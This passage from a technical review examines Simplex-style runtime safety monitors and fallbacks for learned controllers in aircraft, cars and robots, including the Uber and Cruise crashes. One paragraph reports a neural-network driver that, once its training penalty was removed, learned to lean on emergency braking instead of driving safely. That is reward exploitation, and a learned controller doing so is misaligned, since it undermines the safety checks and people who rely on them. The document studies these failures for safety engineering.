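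The return rule may have contributed, because it had no hysteresis. Levelling off also ends the climb that may have opened the path, so the path could close again. The report on the fourth flight names rapid changes between paths and hand-back conditions as the suspected cause of the trips. Nobody confirmed this, and a badly tuned autopilot could produce the same sudden push.

Some hand-backs took so long that the pilot had to cancel them to stay within the test airspace. Pilots generally described hand-backs at low speed, though, as smooth and safe.

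Gahan concludes that the system met all three priorities at 12.5 checks per second. The evidence supports this conclusion for avoiding terrain in the tested cases. The conclusion is harder to accept for "do no harm", because the return of control depended on a second safety system to keep the aircraft within its limits.

That second system also interrupted some escapes as they began. On the fifth flight, a straight climb that started from a banked turn caused a pressure difference in the elevator controls, which tripped the system immediately. If a real mountain had been ahead, one monitor would have cancelled the recovery that another had just started. The Learjet had a safety pilot who could take over, but an aircraft without a pilot would need a rule for which limit takes priority, and perhaps a gentler escape path that satisfies both.

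There is little flight evidence of how well such rules work. NASA's helicopter flights used only one monitor at a time, so they could not reveal conflicts between monitors. The F-35 avoids one possible conflict by never running its automatic system and its manual warning system together. Peticolas and colleagues leave combined protection against collisions with the ground and other aircraft to future tests, and ask how pilots should respond to an "abort" call when such a system is already manoeuvring the aircraft.

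### Flights with learned controllers

Neural networks have flown full-size aircraft, most famously the US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board. But as of late 2026, no public flight results appear to report, for a learned controller, the recovery margin at each handover, the share of nuisance activations and the faults that occur when control returns to it. He and Schumann's work on neural-network taxiing does not provide such results.

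The Learjet method would suit such a test. A neural network could fly toward virtual mountains while the aircraft stayed thousands of feet above real ground. Engineers could repeat each approach with different winds, weights and checking rates. They could also let the network resume control after each recovery to see whether it heads straight back towards the terrain, which a human pilot would rarely do. A network that steers by camera would also need synthetic images, because the mountain exists only in the monitor's map.

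## Switching defects found in automotive tests

A ground collision avoidance system uses a stored map of fixed terrain. A car must detect hazards with sensors as it drives, so its switching monitor can also fail because the sensors or software missed something. Other road users move, so the recoverable region depends on what they do next.

Braking to a stop is the usual backup for a car, but it isn't always safe. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s and both can brake at 6 m/s². If the front car brakes hard and the driver behind takes 1.5 s to react, the cars need to be at least 30 m apart to avoid a collision. If the gap is shorter, a nuisance activation can cause a crash.

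### Checking a learned detector with a simple one

A monitor that relies on the learned controller's perception has the same blind spots, so *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the monitor its own obstacle detector. The learned system was Apollo 5.0, Baidu's driving software. The monitor used Depth Clustering, a geometric algorithm that needs no training, to find obstacles in data from a LiDAR, a rotating laser scanner on the car's roof.

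Whenever either detector produces new results, the monitor checks each obstacle that the simple detector found:

1. If the learned detector also found it, the monitor does nothing.
2. If only the simple detector found it, the monitor works out whether the car could hit it before stopping.
3. If so, the car brakes.

The simple detector doesn't have to tell a pedestrian from a lorry, because a car can avoid an object without knowing what it is. Underestimating the distance to an obstacle only slows the car down, but the safety proof requires a limit on how much the detector can overestimate it.

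The LiDAR fires a vertical fan of beams, and the algorithm calculates the slope between the points where neighbouring beams land. The slope is near 0° on a flat road and near 90° on the back of a car. A change of more than 10° marks the start of an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues proved that on flat ground the algorithm detects any upright obstacle hit by at least two beams, and some hit by only one. Because the beams spread out with distance, an obstacle further away must be taller to guarantee detection.

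The distance at which detection is certain limits the car's speed. If the car brakes at a, the delay before braking is L, and the distance available for stopping is D, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

For their simulated car, Bansal and colleagues assumed 7.5 m/s² of braking, a 0.01 s delay and an obstacle 0.75 m tall. These assumptions gave a speed limit of 17.7 m/s (about 64 km/h), which corresponds to guaranteed detection at about 21 m. The scanner's range was 100 m in clear air, but it falls to 10 m in haze and 1 m in dense fog. With the same margins, the speed limit would be about 12 m/s in haze and under 4 m/s in dense fog.

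The assumed delay of 10 ms was too short. The slowest measured times were 38.4 ms for obstacle detection and 9.8 ms for the checks that follow, which together are nearly five times the assumed delay. Correcting the delay lowers the speed limit only to 17.4 m/s. If the scanner also took 0.1 s to complete each rotation, the limit would be 16.7 m/s.

### What the simple detector catches and misses

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. The recordings contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that the car could have hit, counting an object once for each frame it appeared in. The detector found 7,402 of them automatically. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels. The remaining ten were views of one vehicle that the detector had found but split into two.

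They therefore counted no real misses. This is good evidence for ordinary traffic in clear weather, but weaker than 7,565 independent trials would be, because the same vehicles appear in frame after frame. The researchers had also excluded 5,194 labelled obstacles that were too close for the roof scanner to detect without additional, lower sensors.

They then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle from 10 to 100 m away. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the learned detector's output. At speeds below the limit, Perception Simplex had the same outcomes as a car that braked fully from the start, so braking could not have prevented the remaining collisions. Above the limit, it had more collisions than that car, as the theory predicts, because the detector can find the obstacle too late.

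However, the tests used speeds in steps of 5 m/s, so the fastest test speed below the limit was 15 m/s. At that speed the car needs 15 m to stop and has about 21 m, which leaves 0.4 s to spare. A run at 17.5 m/s would have tested the delay assumption much better.

The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles and, by extension, those moving away. If the car is travelling at 17.7 m/s and another comes towards it at 10 m/s, they meet less than 0.8 s after guaranteed detection. The scanner can also fail with smoke, very reflective or transparent surfaces, and objects thinner than the gap between beams.

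The monitor ignores any obstacle the learned detector has found, even if the car then drives straight at it. Bansal and colleagues accept this gap because swerving into another car to avoid a deer could be worse than hitting the deer. The rule also returns control as soon as the learned detector finds the obstacle, so the brakes could engage and release repeatedly if the detector keeps finding and losing the same object.

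### Letting the monitor use learned lane markings

The monitor in Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it can brake for a parked car in the next lane that the learned detector missed. *Synergistic Simplex*, which shares several authors with that work, lets the monitor use the learned system's lane detection. The car still brakes for a missed obstacle in its own lane, but only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores those further away.

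Safety designers normally forbid a monitor to depend on unverified software. *Synergistic Simplex* permits this if the function the monitor uses neither feeds the function being checked nor depends on it. For example, if lane detection is correct and only obstacle detection fails, the original guarantee still holds.

If lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex. Suppose a lane error has a 50% chance of causing an accident directly and a 50% chance of misleading the monitor, and a missed obstacle has a 50% chance of causing an accident if nothing corrects it. The paper's formulas then give an accident probability of 50% for Perception Simplex, 62.5% for Synergistic Simplex and 75% for the learned system alone.

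How often the lane and obstacle outputs fail together therefore matters. In the tests, one neural network, TransFuser++, produced both from the same camera and LiDAR data. The paper treats them as independent because neither feeds the other, but low sun or an unfamiliar road could degrade both at once.

The researchers ran each design ten times in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a parked obstacle that the learned system had missed.

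| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Perception Simplex stopped for a harmless obstacle in nine of ten runs, and adding lane information reduced this to three. The safety result is less certain, because ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%. The roads had no other traffic, so the tests couldn't show whether an unnecessary stop would cause a rear-end crash. The LiDAR supplied data only twice a second, so a car at 10 m/s would travel 5 m between scans.

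A second link works in the other direction. The monitor sends the missed obstacle's position to the learned system's planner and requests a new plan, and the car brakes only if that plan also fails the safety check. TransFuser++ can't accept such requests, so the researchers tested this link with a different planner in another simulator, nuPlan. In 29 of 39 runs, the planner began a lane change early enough for the car to complete its route. Nobody has yet tested both links in one system, where a lane error could also affect the decision to request a new plan.

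### Learned drivers on small cars and in simulation

In tests of small racing cars, the switch sometimes made driving more dangerous. Musau and colleagues compared three steering controllers with and without a Simplex monitor in simulated one-minute races. Adding up the results for all speeds, obstacle layouts and numbers of opponents gives these totals:

| Controller in normal control | Races with a collision, no monitor | Races with a collision, with monitor |
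|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network using a camera | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The monitor helped the two controllers that crashed most. All ten of the gap follower's crashes with the monitor came in the 0.5 m/s races, which it had finished safely without the monitor. The opponents also drove at 0.5 m/s, so one of them may have hit the car from behind while the backup was driving it at 0.3 m/s. However, the published figures don't show which car hit which, and no such crashes happened in the races with more opponents. Engineers could settle the question by replaying the crashes and restarting the backup at each handover.

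The monitor returned control to the learned controller only after that controller had proposed safe commands for 30 control periods in a row, or 1.5 s. This rules out chattering and limits a one-minute race to about 40 handovers. Musau and colleagues report how much each controller drove but not how often the monitor switched between them.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, a neural network drove a rover along a 20 m corridor. A monitor used LiDAR distances to the front and sides to define three zones. It limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone, and stopped the rover in the innermost. The team set the zone boundaries by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. Jäger and colleagues similarly used trials to choose a prediction horizon for their delivery robot. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of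 the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms sensor period.

The side zones were a weaker point. The team kept them small because the corridor was only 2 m wide and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They justified this partly on the grounds that the network could never command more than 1 m/s. They then broke this assumption by simulating a cyberattack that doubled the network's commands. The rover weaved towards the walls, but the speed limits took effect and it finished without a stop. This result is encouraging, though the paper shows only one such run. A proper test of the side zones would steer the rover towards a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s, as the team did for the front zones.

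A learned driver can also come to rely on the backup for routine braking. *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (2022) trained a neural network to drive through an intersection with rule-based emergency braking as its backup. When the researchers removed the training penalty for triggering the backup, the network still learned to drive smoothly, but relied on emergency braking when it had to give way to another car. It met every requirement except the main safety one. Counting only collisions would miss this defect, because the backup prevents them as long as it works.

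### When driver-assistance functions compete

Production cars have several functions that can command the brakes or accelerator, such as cruise control, traffic sign recognition and emergency braking. An integration component decides which command reaches the actuators. It resembles a switching monitor, except that it chooses among many controllers and the safest choice changes with the situation.

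Suppose a car at 20 m/s is 40 m from a stationary vehicle. Emergency braking requests a deceleration of 6 m/s², which would stop the car in 33.3 m. At the same time, sign recognition requests 3 m/s² for a stop sign further on. If the rules give priority to the sign-recognition request, the car hits the vehicle at 12.6 m/s, even though each function worked as designed.

*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) looks for such failures in two industrial driving systems with four functions each. The search scores each simulation in stages. It first looks for a situation that activates a particular priority rule, then for one in which that rule replaces a command with a less safe one, and finally for one that ends in a violation such as a collision. Searching only for collisions could keep producing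 crashes unrelated to the rules, and trying only to activate every rule could miss the dangerous cases.

The combined search found more than twice as many interaction failures as either simpler approach. Engineers who knew the systems confirmed that these were real faults they had not found in their earlier analysis. The same method would suit a Simplex system with several backups, such as the aircraft with multiple escape paths.

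A 2020 follow-up by the same group, *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, describes a tool that repairs these rules automatically. The tool resolved the known failures in both systems in under 16 hours. Engineers would still need to search for new failures afterwards, because changing a priority can create a conflict that the original tests did not cover.

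### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, with a human operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in its 2019 report.

| Time before impact | What the driving system did |
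|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar first detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.5 s | It judged her partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | It recognised that she was fully in the path, and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 s | The pause ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow gently |

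Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of the pedestrian's earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second pause because of false alarms. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over.

The switch came late. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s, and the software could brake at up to 7 m/s². Even if full braking had begun instantly, the car would have needed 28.6 m to stop, which is 1.4 s of travel at 20 m/s. The software also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³, which raises the stopping distance to about 2.1 s of travel at that speed. The system had therefore left its recoverable region before it recognised the emergency, and the pause then used up most of the time left for braking to reduce the impact speed.

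The backup was also unsafe. If maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system was designed to sound an alarm and slow gently instead of braking hard. This left the operator to handle the emergency, but she was looking at a phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors.

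The Volvo's own emergency braking might have provided an independent backup, but Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system active. The car avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at under 10 mph in the other three.

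Bansal and colleagues list this crash among the failures that motivated Perception Simplex, and say that the perception system ignored the pedestrian's existence. The NTSB's timeline suggests a different fault, because the system had detected her but mispredicted her path. Perception Simplex would probably have counted her as detected and not braked. A monitor for this fault would have to check the predicted paths of detected objects as well as their existence.

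### The 2023 Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 6 m at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise told the US road safety regulator in a recall report that the second movement occurred because the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, to which it responded by moving out of traffic. A technical review that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent found that the pedestrian's legs were still in one camera's view, but the software had stopped tracking her.

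An unsafe backup caused the dragging. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor side impact, when staying in the lane could cause another crash, but it cannot be safe with a person under the car. This was not a late switch, because starting the manoeuvre earlier would not have helped. The car had already reached a safer state by stopping, and the software then left that state because it had misclassified the collision. Whether the car should have braked sooner before the first impact is a separate question.

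Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after certain collisions. Staying put also has risks, for example on a railway crossing or in a fast lane, so engineers need to test both staying put and moving. A test that ended at the first collision would miss the defect behind the recall, so they could start the simulated car just after an impact, place a person beneath or beside it, and give the software the wrong collision type.

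Neither car was a standard Simplex system. Uber relied on a distracted human and a braking function within the same experimental software, while Cruise's pull-over was one behaviour of a larger driving system. Neither company had shown from which states its fallback would be safe, so a monitor had no proven recoverable region to enforce.
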